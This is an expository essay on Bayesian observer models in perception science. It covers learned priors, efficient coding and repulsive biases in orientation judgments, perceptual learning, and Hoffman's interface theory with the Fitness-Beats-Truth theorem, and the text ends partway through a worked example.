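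Suppose that light comes from below in one scene in five, and that each new scene contains a shadow that indicates the direction correctly 95 per cent of the time. An observer who always trusts the shadow will be right 95 per cent of the time. There is an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) that the first ten scenes all have light from above. After that history, an observer who copies the observed frequencies into the prior will give light from below a probability of zero, ignore every shadow, and be right only 80 per cent of the time. An observer who adds one imaginary scene of each kind to the count starts with odds of 11 to 1 against light from below, which a shadow 19 times as probable under light from below can overcome. Averaged over all possible histories, the copier is right about 1.6 percentage points less often than an observer who always trusts the shadow, and nearly all of that loss comes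 from the histories in which the first ten scenes all have light from above.

If light comes from below in only one scene in fifty, the comparison reverses, and an observer who ignores the shadows will be right 98 per cent of the time while one who trusts them will be right 95 per cent of the time. Using the imaginary scenes therefore assumes that light from above and light from below are not too unequal in frequency. It is the best choice if all frequencies are equally plausible beforehand, and that assumption is itself a prior about environments.

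Feldman concludes that when observers are uncertain about their environment, as they nearly always are, their priors should shift from the observed frequencies toward simpler and more entropic distributions. Entropy, defined as −Σ p log₂ p for probabilities p, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is 0 bits for the copier, 0.41 bits for the observer who says 1/12, and 1 bit for one who thinks both directions equally likely. A simpler prior has fewer details to get wrong. For example, it might have one smooth peak centred on "above" instead of a separate spike for every direction the observer has encountered.

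This matters to adults as well as infants, because scenes differ in many ways at once. If the only difference were whether light came from above or below, a thousand scenes lit from above would reduce the probability of light from below to 1 in 1,002, even with the imaginary scenes included, and adults have seen far more than a thousand scenes. But 40 yes-or-no features have about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a person who took in three new scenes a second for 16 hours a day would need some 17,000 years to see that many scenes. The observed frequency of nearly every combination is therefore 0, however long the observer lives. Adding an imaginary scene for each combination would not help, because the imaginary scenes would far outnumber the real ones. Even with just eight directions of light, ten scenes lit from above and one imaginary scene for each direction leave 39 per cent of the probability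 on directions the observer has never seen. A simplifying assumption does help, such as the one in the disc example that shape and lighting are independent. If all 40 features are independent, the observer has to learn only 40 numbers. I think Feldman's advice is hardest to avoid here.

### Bayesian but not optimal

An observer is Bayesian if it combines its own prior and likelihood by Bayes' rule, and optimal if it does as well as the ideal observer. An observer can be Bayesian without being optimal, because Bayes' rule can be applied to false beliefs. Ma and colleagues list several ways this can happen. The observer may not have finished learning how scenes produce images, or the real process may be too complicated to learn, so the observer has to approximate it. A person may also bring expectations from everyday life into a laboratory where they are false, or may have had no instruction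 or practice in the task.

Conversely, someone who had learned by trial and error to reduce every reading of a flash's position by a fifth would match the ideal observer in the earlier example without having a prior. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, object to treating "probabilistic" and "optimal" as the same thing. They criticize models of word learning and everyday physical reasoning, but the objection applies equally to vision.

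Whether an observer is optimal also depends on where the test takes place. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.8 to light from above will judge the shaded disc correctly 80 per cent of the time in a world with that lighting. If an experimenter lights four discs in five from below, the same person will be right 20 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues note that researchers usually define optimality by the statistics of the experiment, partly because they rarely know the natural ones. They also warn that a natural prior may be hard to override in a short experiment, and that people may use something between the natural and experimental priors, or change their prior during the experiment. An observer can therefore score poorly in the laboratory while reasoning correctly from a prior that works well outdoors.

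A wrong model can also make people inconsistent, which is easy to mistake for noisy senses. Suppose a flash comes with a click from the same place. The eyes locate it with a standard deviation of 5 degrees and the ears with one of 10, and the observer has no expectations about position. The best estimate gives the eyes a weight of 0.8 and the ears 0.2, and its variance is

0.8² × 25 + 0.2² × 100 = 20

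or a standard deviation of 4.5 degrees. An observer who wrongly believes that the ears are as reliable as the eyes will weight them equally. The variance is then 0.25 × 25 + 0.25 × 100 = 31.25, or a standard deviation of 5.6 degrees. Both observers are right on average and have the same eyes and ears, but the second lets through more of the noise. A researcher who assumed correct weighting would have to invent extra noise to explain the difference. One who had measured sight and hearing separately would know that the weights were wrong.

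In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (2012), Jeffrey Beck and colleagues proposed that much of the variability in behaviour that scientists attribute to noise in the brain comes from inference with a wrong or approximate model, especially in complex tasks.

### Learning a prior through biased senses

An observer who set out to copy the frequencies of scenes would first have to perceive those scenes accurately. Scarfe and Hibbard show what might go wrong, using the angle at which the eyes turn inward to look at a near object. If each eye turns inward by an angle θ, and h is half the distance between the eyes, an object straight ahead is at a distance

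D = h / tan θ

With eyes 6.5 centimetres apart, each eye turns inward about 3.7 degrees to look at an object half a metre away and 1.9 degrees for one a metre away. The angle changes little at greater distances, so a small error in reading it causes a large error in perceived distance, especially when the angle is read as too small. If the visual system reads the angle for the one-metre object as 0.79 degrees too small, it will place the object at 174 centimetres. If it reads the angle as 0.79 degrees too large, it will place the object at 70 centimetres.

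The posterior over distance is therefore lopsided, so the model's estimate depends on the loss function. Choosing the mean overestimates far distances, choosing the median produces almost no bias, and choosing the peak underestimates them. People also underestimate far distances. In a 2001 experiment by Viguier and colleagues, participants moved a point of light to match the distance of an earlier target. They were accurate at short range but fell increasingly short for farther targets, even though their eyes had converged correctly. Scarfe and Hibbard found that choosing the peak fits these results well if the noise in the angle has a standard deviation of 0.79 degrees. One earlier study estimated this noise at 50 to 60 arc minutes, or 0.8 to 1 degree, when people judge absolute distance. Studies in which people align two lines, one shown to each eye, give less than 0.2 degrees, which would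 be far too little to fit the results.

Scarfe and Hibbard describe their prior for distance as flat, but this is questionable. When they convert from angle to distance, they multiply the likelihood by h/(h² + D²). A likelihood ordinarily needs no such factor, because it is the probability of the measured angle, not of the distance. The factor acts as a prior favouring near distances, and it has the same form as the distance prior that they later show to be equivalent to a flat prior over angles. By their formula, an observer whose reading is exactly right for an object one metre away will judge it to be about 78 centimetres away. With a prior that was actually flat over distance, the same rule would give about a metre.

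Whatever the source of the bias, an observer who learned from these percepts would learn the wrong frequencies. By the same formula, objects between 50 and 100 centimetres away would seem to be between 46 and 78 centimetres away. A tally of these perceived distances would include none beyond 78 centimetres and some below 50, where there were no objects. Scarfe and Hibbard simulated the process with 200 scenes, each made of scanned objects such as apples, carrots and pine cones on a 35-centimetre square. They computed which points both eyes could see and passed the true distances through their model. The resulting prior lacked some of the farthest distances, compressed the rest toward the observer, and contained some that occurred in none of the scenes. They don't claim that these scenes represent the world, and their point doesn't depend on it.

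One objection is that people have other information about distance and can correct themselves by reaching for things. Scarfe and Hibbard reply that people misjudge distances even in real settings with many cues, and that combining cues doesn't necessarily calibrate them. They also suggest that a prior over the angle of the eyes could avoid the problem, because the visual system can access that signal directly. Such a prior could match the signal's frequencies even if people perceived distance inaccurately. An evolved prior would also avoid the problem, because natural selection depends on the consequences of an animal's estimates, not on the animal's own count of scenes.

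### How frequencies come back

Even if a prior is a belief, its effect on accuracy still depends on frequencies in the environment. In the flash example, the observer's average squared error was 16 + 0.04V, where V was the true variance of the flashes. The observer's beliefs affected only the two constants.

The same is true of beliefs about separate categories. Suppose light comes from below with frequency f and an observer gives it probability q. A standard measure of how badly the observer predicts is the average number of bits of surprise per scene:

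−f log₂ q − (1 − f) log₂ (1 − q)

An observer's average surprise is smallest when q, its prior probability for an event, equals f, the event's frequency. If f is 0.2, the average surprise is 0.72 bits for a prior of 0.2, 0.82 for a prior of 1/12, and 1 for a prior of 1/2. With a prior of 0, the surprise is infinite the first time the event occurs. So an observer's prior may be a belief, but the belief that would serve it best over many scenes is one that matches the frequency.

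Feldman's overfitting argument, that a copied prior leads to poor performance in the same environment later, assumes that the environment has frequencies that persist and that performance depends on them. His two arguments are compatible as long as the first is about what an observer can know and the second is about what an observer should do without that knowledge. Together they imply that observers can try to match the frequencies but can't know them.

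A defender of the standard account can accept most of this by claiming only that the prior performs nearly as well as the frequencies would. A small mismatch between the two is no evidence against this weaker claim, because small mismatches add little error. The weaker claim also makes measurements harder to interpret. If a person's prior is somewhat broader than the distribution in the scans, that person may have failed to learn the frequencies, or may have learned from a limited sample and left room for scenes not yet seen.

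## The view that the environment shapes the senses as well as the prior

In the models so far, the environment affects only the observer's prior, and the senses are fixed. In the flash example, the readings scatter by 5 degrees whatever the environment is like. But evolution and experience can change eyes and brains as well as expectations. In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed principles for how they might do so. These led to efficient coding, the idea that a sensory system gives most of its limited precision to the stimuli it encounters most often. If vision works this way, the environment shapes the likelihood too, and a modeller can no longer choose the prior and the likelihood separately.

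Tilted lines are the main test case. Vertical and horizontal, which vision scientists call the cardinal orientations, are more common than the diagonals. An observer whose prior matches these frequencies should therefore see a line tilted 10 degrees from horizontal as slightly closer to horizontal than it is. People usually see it as more tilted instead, which looks like the reverse of Bayesian inference because the percept moves away from the most common value. Wei and Stocker, in *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood*, show this error in data from as early as 1965.

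### Orientation in photographs and in people

Cardinal edges dominate most views of the world. *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes* reports that they already dominate what infants see at three weeks of age.

In 2011 three vision scientists at New York University compared this regularity with people's priors. They analyzed 653 photographs of natural scenes. A program measured how brightness changed horizontally and vertically at each pixel, combined the measurements over 5-by-5-pixel squares, and kept the places with a strong edge in one clear direction. A histogram of these directions peaked at vertical and horizontal and dipped at the diagonals.

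The researchers then inferred the priors of five observers, two of whom were on the research team, from behaviour alone. On each trial, an observer saw two arrays of about 37 small striped patches side by side for less than a second, then said whether the right-hand array was, on average, clockwise or anticlockwise of the left-hand one. In a low-noise array, all the patches had the same tilt. In a high-noise array, their tilts varied around the average with a standard deviation of about 22 degrees.

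When the two arrays were equally noisy, any bias affected both and cancelled out, so the answers showed only how finely people could discriminate. With low-noise arrays, they discriminated best near vertical and horizontal, which is known as the oblique effect. When one array was noisier, a Bayesian observer would rely more on the prior for that array, and the biases would no longer cancel. The noisier array did look closer to the nearest cardinal orientation than a low-noise array with the same average tilt. The difference reached 12 degrees at some intermediate tilts and vanished at the cardinals and the diagonals, where the prior has no slope and so creates no bias.

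For each observer, the researchers fitted the smooth prior that made a simulated Bayesian observer best reproduce that person's answers. All five priors peaked at the cardinals and dipped at the diagonals, much like the histogram from the photographs. That histogram predicted the five observers' pooled answers better than the fitted prior did, even though only the fitted prior had been adjusted to those answers. A simulated observer with a flat prior showed either no bias or a small one in the wrong direction.

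This is better evidence for a matched prior than the laser scans of distance, because the researchers recovered the prior without using the photographs. Oddly, the priors resembled photographs of natural scenes more than photographs of buildings, although people who visit a New York laboratory presumably see plenty of buildings. A more serious limit is that the method measures only the difference between two biases, since the low-noise array used as the standard could itself have looked more tilted than it was.

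### How a common value can repel

Wei and Stocker showed in 2012 that the error away from the cardinals follows from efficient coding if the observer also interprets the signal by Bayes' rule. They measure precision by the Fisher information, J, which is larger the more sharply the response of the neurons changes with the stimulus, compared with the noise. When noise is low, the readings of a stimulus have a variance of about 1/J. If a population of neurons has a fixed budget of activity and carries as much information as possible about a stimulus θ, then

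√J(θ) ∝ p(θ)

so a tilt that is twice as common has readings with half the standard deviation.

Such a code places each tilt θ on a scale at F(θ), the fraction of lines the observer meets that have a smaller tilt. Common tilts are spread out along the scale and rare ones are crowded together, while the noise is the same size everywhere on it.

Suppose tilts grow rarer away from horizontal according to p(θ) = e^(−θ/20)/20, with θ in degrees, ignoring the second peak at vertical. Then F(θ) = 1 − e^(−θ/20), and a line tilted by 20 degrees sits at 0.632 on the ruler. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.05 on the ruler. Two standard deviations either side of 0.632 are 0.532 and 0.732, which correspond to tilts of 15.2 and 26.3 degrees. The likelihood therefore extends 4.8 degrees toward horizontal and 6.3 degrees away from it, with the longer tail on the side of the rarer tilts because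 the code is less precise there.

The prior is flat on the ruler, since equal lengths cover equal shares of lines, so the posterior there is as symmetrical as the noise. Converting the posterior back to degrees stretches the side with the steeper tilts, so its mean is 20.2 degrees even when the reading is exactly right. Readings also scatter from trial to trial, and the same stretching raises the average estimate to 20.4 degrees. The observer overestimates the tilt even though its prior in degrees favors shallow tilts.

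For any smooth prior and low noise, the average bias is approximately

bias(θ) ≈ C × d/dθ [1/p(θ)²]

where C is a positive constant that grows with the noise. On a ruler with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, C is σ²/2. In the example 1/p² is 400e^(θ/10), which has a slope of 296 at 20 degrees, and multiplying by 0.00125 gives 0.37. The rule requires the prior to rise or fall steadily across the width of the likelihood, so it breaks down at a peak, where by symmetry there is no bias.

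The result depends on the loss function. An observer who chose the median of the posterior would put the line at 20.2 degrees on average, and one who chose the peak would put it at 19.8, on the side the prior favours. "Anti-Bayesian" is therefore a misleading name for these percepts, since an observer can follow Bayes' rule exactly and err in either direction.

Wei and Stocker (2015), in *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts*, also stress the prediction that noise inside the observer and noise in the image have different effects. Neural noise makes the likelihood lopsided. Scatter in the image, as in the high-noise arrays, widens the likelihood equally on both sides, which leaves the repulsion unchanged and strengthens the pull of the prior. If the tilts in the example were also scattered by 5 degrees in the image, the average estimate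 would drop from 20.4 to about 19.1 degrees.

This explains how both sets of findings about orientation can be true. A clean array looks too tilted compared with a noise-free reference, and a noisy array looks closer to the cardinals than the clean one does. Tomassini, Morgan and Solomon increased the variance of the orientations in *Orientation Uncertainty Reduces Perceived Obliquity* and found the bias toward the cardinals, as the New York researchers later did. Wei and Stocker's model reproduces both patterns with one prior, in which the cardinals are twice as common as the diagonals.

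The model also predicts about one and a half times as many neurons tuned to the cardinals as to the diagonals, which is close to the ratio that physiologists have measured in monkeys and cats. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* estimates the precision of orientation coding from people's judgments and from activity in their visual cortex. Both estimates are higher for the cardinals, which are also more common than the diagonals in photographs. *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* reports that artificial systems trained on naturalistic films develop the same preference, so it seems to need little more than exposure to ordinary images.

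### Bias and discriminability

Precise coding should also help people to tell similar stimuli apart. Let D(θ) be the discrimination threshold, the smallest difference from θ that a person can reliably detect. Wei and Stocker (2017), in *Lawful relation between perceptual bias and discriminability*, assume that D is proportional to 1/√J. Efficient coding makes that proportional to 1/p, and substituting into the rule for bias gives

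bias(θ) ∝ d/dθ [D(θ)²]

The prior has dropped out, so researchers can test the relation without measuring the environment.

For orientation, thresholds are lowest at the cardinals and highest at the diagonals, so the relation predicts no bias at either and repulsion from the cardinals in between. Wei and Stocker found the same pattern for the direction of a moving object, of one's own movement and of an arrow. Other quantities follow Weber's law, so their thresholds are a fixed fraction of the stimulus. If that fraction is a tenth, D² is 0.01θ² and its slope is 0.02θ, so the bias should grow in proportion to the stimulus. The fineness of a striped pattern and the rate of a flicker fit this prediction, but perceived speed fits only with the sign reversed.

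The relation also seems to hold when context changes perception. In the tilt illusion, surrounding lines push the apparent tilt of a central patch away from their own, and they change the thresholds for the patch as the relation predicts. Viewing one orientation for a long time has similar effects.

The theory predicted a link between the two measurements that no one had previously had a reason to look for, which counts in its favour. But the test is loose. Wei and Stocker took most of their data from published studies, so thresholds and biases often come from different people. The orientation thresholds date from 1983 and the orientation biases from 2010. The theory determines the shape of the bias but not its size, and even its sign can change with the loss function. Wei and Stocker also expect the relation to fail when most of the uncertainty comes from the image.

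### Attraction, repulsion and the edges of a range

Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, divide the bias into three parts. Two of these researchers had published the general theory the year before, and applied it to orientation, colour and magnitude. For an observer who reports the mean of the posterior, with low noise,

bias ≈ regression from the edges + d/dθ (1/J) + (1/J) × d/dθ (ln p)

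The term d/dθ (1/J) is repulsion from precisely coded values, and it depends only on the senses. The term with ln p is attraction to the prior, which is stronger where the coding is less precise. Away from the edges the two combine into

bias ≈ (1/J) × d/dθ [ln(p/J)]

so estimates shift toward values at which p/J is larger. Repulsion outweighs attraction wherever precision, as measured by J, falls off faster than the prior. Under Wei and Stocker's form of efficient coding J is proportional to p², so p/J is proportional to 1/p and estimates always shift toward rarer values.

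The line tilted by 20 degrees shows how the balance changes. At that tilt, the readings have a standard deviation of 2.7 degrees in every row.

| Observer | Repulsion | Attraction | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision follows the prior | +0.74° | −0.37° | +0.37° |
| Same precision at every tilt | 0 | −0.37° | −0.37° |
| Precision follows the frequencies, but the observer expects all tilts equally | +0.74° | 0 | +0.74° |
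| Precision follows the prior, and the image scatters by 5° | +0.74° | −1.62° | −0.88° |

Regression from the edges matters when a quantity has a highest or lowest possible value. For example, when someone judges what percentage of a set of dots is black, the answer can't be above 100. If the true figure is 99, most of the values compatible with a noisy reading are lower, so the average estimate is too low. This effect dominates when the true value is within about the size of the noise from the edge, and it fades quickly farther away.

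*Repulsion from the Prior* (2017) proves that an observer who has a true prior and reports the posterior mean cannot overestimate every value, because the average estimate must equal the average stimulus. The rule for the tilted line appears to contradict this because it gives an overestimate at every tilt, but the rule fails for the steepest lines. The 5 per cent of lines steeper than 60 degrees share the last 5 per cent of the ruler, a stretch no longer than the standard deviation of the noise. The end of the ruler forces estimates of the steepest of these lines down by enough to cancel all the small overestimates.

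The decomposition also shows that the relation between bias and thresholds does not depend on Wei and Stocker's version of efficient coding. If √J is proportional to p^q, where q is 1 in their version, the bias is (1 − 1/(2q)) times the slope of D². The relation therefore holds for every positive q except one half, where attraction and repulsion cancel. Estimates are biased away from common values when q is above one half and toward them when it is below. Morais and Pillow derived the same law for a large family of optimal codes in *Power-law efficient neural codes provide general link between perceptual bias and discriminability* (2018). Data that fit the law therefore support a connection between precision and the prior, but they do not show that the senses maximise information.

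### What the view keeps and what it adds

Wei and Stocker's observer satisfies all five matching assumptions of the standard account. The true orientation is among its hypotheses, its prior equals the frequencies of orientations in the environment, its likelihood describes its real sensory noise, its loss rewards accuracy, and it computes correctly. Its percepts are systematically biased, as were those of the ideal observer of flashes, because in both cases the estimate with the smallest average squared error is biased.

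In the standard account, the amount of sensory noise is a fact about the observer's body, and the likelihood only has to describe it correctly. Under efficient coding, the noise depends on the environment, which adds a sixth kind of match, between the precision of the senses and the prior. An observer who moved to a world full of diagonals would have the wrong prior and also senses that are most precise for the least common orientations. Learning the new frequencies would correct only the prior.

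The sixth match can also hold without the second, between the prior and the frequencies. Wei and Stocker pointed out in 2017 that attending to a place or feature affects thresholds and biases roughly as their law requires, although it does not make that place or feature more common. They suggest that the prior behind both the code and the interpretation may then be a subjective expectation. Their model works the same way in that case, but it no longer implies that perception is accurate in the environment.

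A simulation by the New York researchers raises a question about the fifth assumption, correct computation. They gave a population of model neurons the extra cells and narrower tuning at the cardinals that physiologists have recorded, then averaged the neurons' preferred orientations, weighting each by the neuron's activity. Nothing in the procedure represented a prior, yet the estimates reproduced the bias toward the cardinals in the noisier arrays, because the many neurons tuned to the cardinals dominated the average. The same concentration of neurons can thus shift percepts away from the cardinals or toward them, depending on how later stages of the brain use the signals.

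### Whether precision follows the prior

Tong and colleagues tested the sixth match by fitting the prior and the precision separately. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* is more optimistic about this approach than earlier research. They first used existing data from 86 people who had judged what percentage of the dots in an array had a given colour. People tend to overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones. The best-fitting model had a U-shaped code, most precise near 0 and 100 per cent, and repulsion from those ends explained most of the bias. A model with equal precision throughout fitted badly near the ends. Regression alone also fitted badly there, because it should be strongest at 0 and 100, where people show no bias. Forcing the prior to match the code also made the fit substantially worse.

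Twenty-six new participants then did the same task in a changed environment, where the percentages clustered around two values, one on each side of 50. Their estimates shifted toward both clusters, whereas they should have shifted away if precision had followed the new frequencies. The fitted prior had two peaks that lined up with the clusters, while the fitted code kept its U shape. A model that tied the code and the prior together predicted a bias in the wrong direction near each cluster.

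This counts against the strongest version of the view. Wei and Stocker (2017) inferred from contextual effects that the code and the prior can change together within moments, but in the dot experiment only the prior changed within a session. This kind of task also can't rule out that participants adjusted their answers without any change in how the dots looked. Precision could still be related to the frequencies people encounter over a lifetime. Testing that for percentages would require counting the proportions people encounter, as the New York researchers counted edges in photographs.

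Slow adjustment of the code would fit what happens during development. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* describes classic experiments in which researchers raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. The kittens behaved as if blind to the orientation they had missed, and an unusually large share of their neurons responded to the one they had seen. The bias in their neurons persisted after years of normal vision.

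Experience over shorter periods has mixed effects. In *A Bayesian and efficient observer model*, people's estimates were attracted to stimuli they had just seen and repelled from those further in the past. Bayesian interpretation combined with efficient coding could produce both effects, but Bayesian interpretation alone could not. In *Motion direction biases around the clock*, one direction of motion became common during the experiment, but participants were not consistently drawn to it or repelled from it. Their uncertain answers gathered around the cardinal directions instead, as if long experience outweighed the evidence from one session. The review *Bayesian Observer Models in Visual Perception* (Sun, 2025) lists how long-term and short-term priors combine among its open questions.

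Practice makes discrimination more precise, so training provides another test. In *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance*, Szpiro, Burlingham and colleagues (2025) showed people dots that moved almost horizontally among others that moved at random. Participants either said whether the motion was clockwise or anticlockwise of horizontal, or turned a line to match its direction. Before training, they already overestimated the angle, reporting about 12 degrees, for example, when the true direction was 4. Seven people then practised the first task for three days, seven practised the second, and seven did not practise. Nobody received feedback.

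Both kinds of practice improved discrimination. Before training, participants needed about 48 per cent of the dots to move together to answer correctly three times in four. Afterwards the trained groups needed about 34 per cent, while the untrained group hardly changed. But estimates came no closer to the true direction in 13 of the 14 people who trained, and in 7 of them the repulsion from horizontal grew.

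Wei and Stocker had predicted that learning would add repulsion, but under their rule repulsion can grow only if precision improves most around horizontal, so that thresholds rise more steeply on either side. If practice reduced the noise equally for all directions, the bias should shrink, since halving σ² halves it. In the experiment, discrimination improved by similar amounts at 2, 4 and 8 degrees, which doesn't settle whether precision improved most around horizontal.

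Szpiro and colleagues explain their results with a different model. Its neurons over-represent directions near horizontal, as efficient coding requires, and training makes them respond more strongly, but later stages treat the neurons as if they were evenly spaced. The model also classifies the motion as above or below horizontal before it estimates the angle, and then discards all evidence for the other side. This classification alone produces a large bias. For example, if the true direction is 4 degrees above horizontal and the measurement is exactly right, a likelihood with a standard deviation of 8 degrees has an average of 8.1 degrees once the part below horizontal is removed. The classification also explains why people's answers often fell into two clusters, one on each side of horizontal, which a version of the model without it could not reproduce. Without the uneven coding, the model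 still overestimated the angles, but by much less than people did.

In Wei and Stocker's model, the likelihood correctly accounts for how precise the observer's senses are at each value, whereas in the model by Szpiro and colleagues, the likelihood doesn't match how the observer's neurons actually respond. Reducing the noise should distinguish the two models. As the noise approaches zero, an observer with a correct likelihood will see every direction accurately, but one with a mismatched likelihood will still see the distortion its neurons introduce.

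## The view that percepts track fitness, not the world

Every observer described so far estimates something that is really there. The driver in the fog may misjudge the distance to the car ahead, but there is a car at some distance. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, doubts even this. He and his collaborators defend the interface theory of perception, which holds that evolution shaped percepts to guide useful action, not to describe the world. If they are right, objects, shapes and distances may belong only to our percepts, and a better prior would not bring those percepts any closer to the world.

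*The interface theory of perception*, by Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, is more about whether our percepts have the right vocabulary to describe the world at all than about how accurate our estimates are.

Some animals manage with percepts that describe very little of the world. Dragonflies find water to lay their eggs in by looking for horizontally polarised light. Oil slicks and shiny tombstones also reflect such light, sometimes more strongly than water does, and dragonflies lay eggs on them. Male jewel beetles look for something glossy, dimpled and brown, and they have swarmed over discarded beer bottles of the right shade while ignoring females. Marr accepted that houseflies see this way but made an exception for people. Hoffman and colleagues see no grounds for the exception, since natural selection produced human vision too.

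### Separating the percepts from the world

Computational evolutionary perception, a framework Hoffman and Singh set out in 2012, replaces the single set of scenes in standard Bayesian models with two sets, the possible states of the world (W) and the organism's possible percepts (X). It assumes nothing about W except that its events have probabilities. A perceptual strategy, P, maps each world state to a percept or, if the senses are noisy, to a probability for each percept.

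Fitness is a separate function, f(w, o, s, a), which gives the number of fitness points that an organism o in state s gains from an action of type a when the world is in state w. A steak gives many points to a hungry tiger that wants to eat, but none to a well-fed tiger looking for a mate or to a cow in any state. Once the organism, its state and the type of action are fixed, fitness depends only on w. Natural selection favours maps that help the organism collect more points.

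Hoffman and Singh classify perceptual strategies by how closely X has to correspond to W. "Structure" here means relations among states, such as an order from less to more.

| Strategy | What the percepts must be | What the map must preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Naive realist | All the states of the world | All structure |
| Strong critical realist | Some of the states of the world | All structure in that part |
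| Weak critical realist | Anything | All structure |
| Interface | Anything | Only what is needed to assign probabilities |

Each kind is a special case of the one below it. A thermometer resembles a weak critical realist because a higher column means a warmer room, though the column's height is not itself a temperature. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate the interface strategy with a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon in the corner of the screen may stand for a file that is not blue, rectangular or in the corner of the computer, yet dragging the icon to the bin deletes the file. In these terms, Marr thought that people were strong critical realists and that flies had only an interface. According to Hoffman and colleagues, most Bayesian modellers hold a mixed view in which shapes belong to the world and colours do not.

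### Seeing quantity or seeing fitness

Hoffman and Singh imagine an animal with only four percepts, the colours red, yellow, blue and green. Each territory in its world contains between 0 and 100 units of a resource, with every quantity equally common. Fitness peaks at 25 and 75 units and falls to zero at 0, 50 and 100. They draw the fitness curve without giving an equation, but 100 × sin²(πw/50), where w is the quantity, has the right shape and can be used to calculate values for the example.

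One observer divides the range into four equal steps of quantity. The other divides it by fitness, so that green means a quantity near either peak and red means a quantity far from both.

| Colour | Quantity, if the observer divides by quantity | Average fitness | Distance from the nearest peak, if the observer divides by fitness | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 to 25 | 50 | 18.75 to 25 | 5 |
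| Yellow | 25 to 50 | 50 | 12.5 to 18.75 | 31 |
| Blue | 50 to 75 | 50 | 6.25 to 12.5 | 69 |
| Green | 75 to 100 | 50 | 0 to 6.25 | 95 |

Suppose both observers must choose between a territory with 48 units, worth 1.6 fitness points, and one with 71, worth 94. The observer who divides by quantity sees yellow and blue. Both colours have an average fitness of 50, so this observer can only choose at random. The observer who divides by fitness sees red and green, and takes the green territory. Over many random pairs of territories, choosing at random earns an average of 50 points and choosing by fitness colour earns 69, while knowing the exact fitness of every territory would earn only 70.

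The ranking reverses if the task is to estimate the quantity. The observer who divides by quantity is typically wrong by about 7 units. For the observer who divides by fitness, each colour is equally consistent with quantities on either side of 50, so the posterior mean is always 50 and the typical error is 29 units.

The exact tie between the four quantity colours depends on where the boundaries fall. With eight equal steps instead of four, half the colours would have an average fitness of 18 and the other half 82. An observer who saw quantities in their true order could then earn about 66 points. If fitness rose with quantity, dividing by quantity and dividing by fitness would group the quantities in the same way.

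Justin Mark let maps of this kind evolve in a simulation that Hoffman and colleagues describe. Robots collected drink cans from a grid whose squares held between 0 and 10 cans each. Emptying a square earned 10 points if it held 5 cans, fewer the further the number was from 5, and none for 0 or 10. A robot saw each square only as red or green. Its genes determined how it moved and which colour it saw for each number of cans, with 2,048 possible maps from numbers to colours. After 500 generations, all the skilled robots used one colour for 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans and the other for 2 to 8. If every number of cans is equally common, squares of the first colour earn an average of 0.5 points and squares of the second earn 6.6. If a robot instead used one colour for 0 to 5 cans and the other for 6 to 10, the averages would be 4.8 and 3.8, and the colours would help it very little in choosing where to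 forage.

Mark et al. (2010) add that an interface needs less information than a faithful description, which saves time and energy. In 2012 Hoffman and Singh reported that strict interface strategies (those that are not also realist) beat realist ones in a variety of simulated worlds, but they still called the general question open. In 2015, writing with Prakash, they concluded more confidently that realist strategies have a chance only when fitness rises or falls steadily with the true quantity.

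### Bayes' rule inside the interface

Hoffman and Singh keep Bayesian inference but change what the observer infers. In their model, the observer has at least two sets of percepts, such as flat image patterns (Y) and three-dimensional scenes (X), and the world (W) produces both through separate maps. The likelihood and the posterior work exactly as in the standard account, but the observer infers one set of percepts from another, and W is not part of the inference.

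The prior therefore becomes the probability that the world will produce each percept, which Hoffman and colleagues call the pushdown of the world's probabilities through the map. The territories example shows how much information about the world this can lose. If every quantity is equally common, both observers should give each colour a prior of 0.25. If quantities below 25 then become twice as common as the rest, the observer who divides by quantity should raise the prior for red to 0.4 and lower the others to 0.2. The observer who divides by fitness should change nothing, because all four colours occur equally often within each quarter of the range. Its prior matches the frequencies of its percepts perfectly both before and after a large change in the world.

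Hoffman and colleagues argue that a loss function can't substitute for a fitness function. A loss function compares the observer's estimate with the true state, so both must belong to the same set. A fitness function depends on the world state, the organism, its condition and what it is doing, but not on an estimate. Under Geisler and Kersten's proposal to base the loss on fitness, the observer's hypotheses would therefore still include the true scene.

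The theory also limits what a measurement can establish. Yang and Purves tested people's perception of distance against laser scans, but a scanner gives its results as distances, and the theory questions whether the world contains distances. Hoffman and Singh treat rulers and lasers as extensions of perception that use the same spatial vocabulary with more precision. On this view, a match between people's priors and the scans shows only that two human descriptions agree. Agreement between people doesn't show that their percepts match the world either, because members of a species could share the same interface.

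If no percept is true of the world, an illusion can't be a departure from the truth, so Hoffman and colleagues redefine it as a percept that fails to guide adaptive behaviour. For example, miraculin, a protein in certain red berries, makes sour food taste sweet. It is hard to say what a molecule's true taste would be, but an animal that needed sugar and relied on the sweet taste would eat the wrong food.

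### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, replace simulations with a theorem. They compare two ways of choosing between territories. Both use the same map from world states to percepts, the same prior and the same fitness function, and compute a posterior over world states for each available percept.

The "Truth" strategy finds the most probable world state for each percept, looks up that state's fitness, and chooses the percept with the highest value. For each percept, the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the fitness of all the world states, weighted by their posterior probabilities, without settling on any one state. It then chooses the percept with the highest average.

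They illustrate the difference with three foods and two percepts.

| Food | Prior | Probability of percept 1 | Probability of percept 2 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Given percept 1, the posterior probabilities of A, B and C are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. Given percept 2, they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. Truth therefore takes percept 1 to be food B, worth 4, and percept 2 to be food C, worth 3, and chooses percept 1. But the average fitness is

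percept 1: (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 13 = 5

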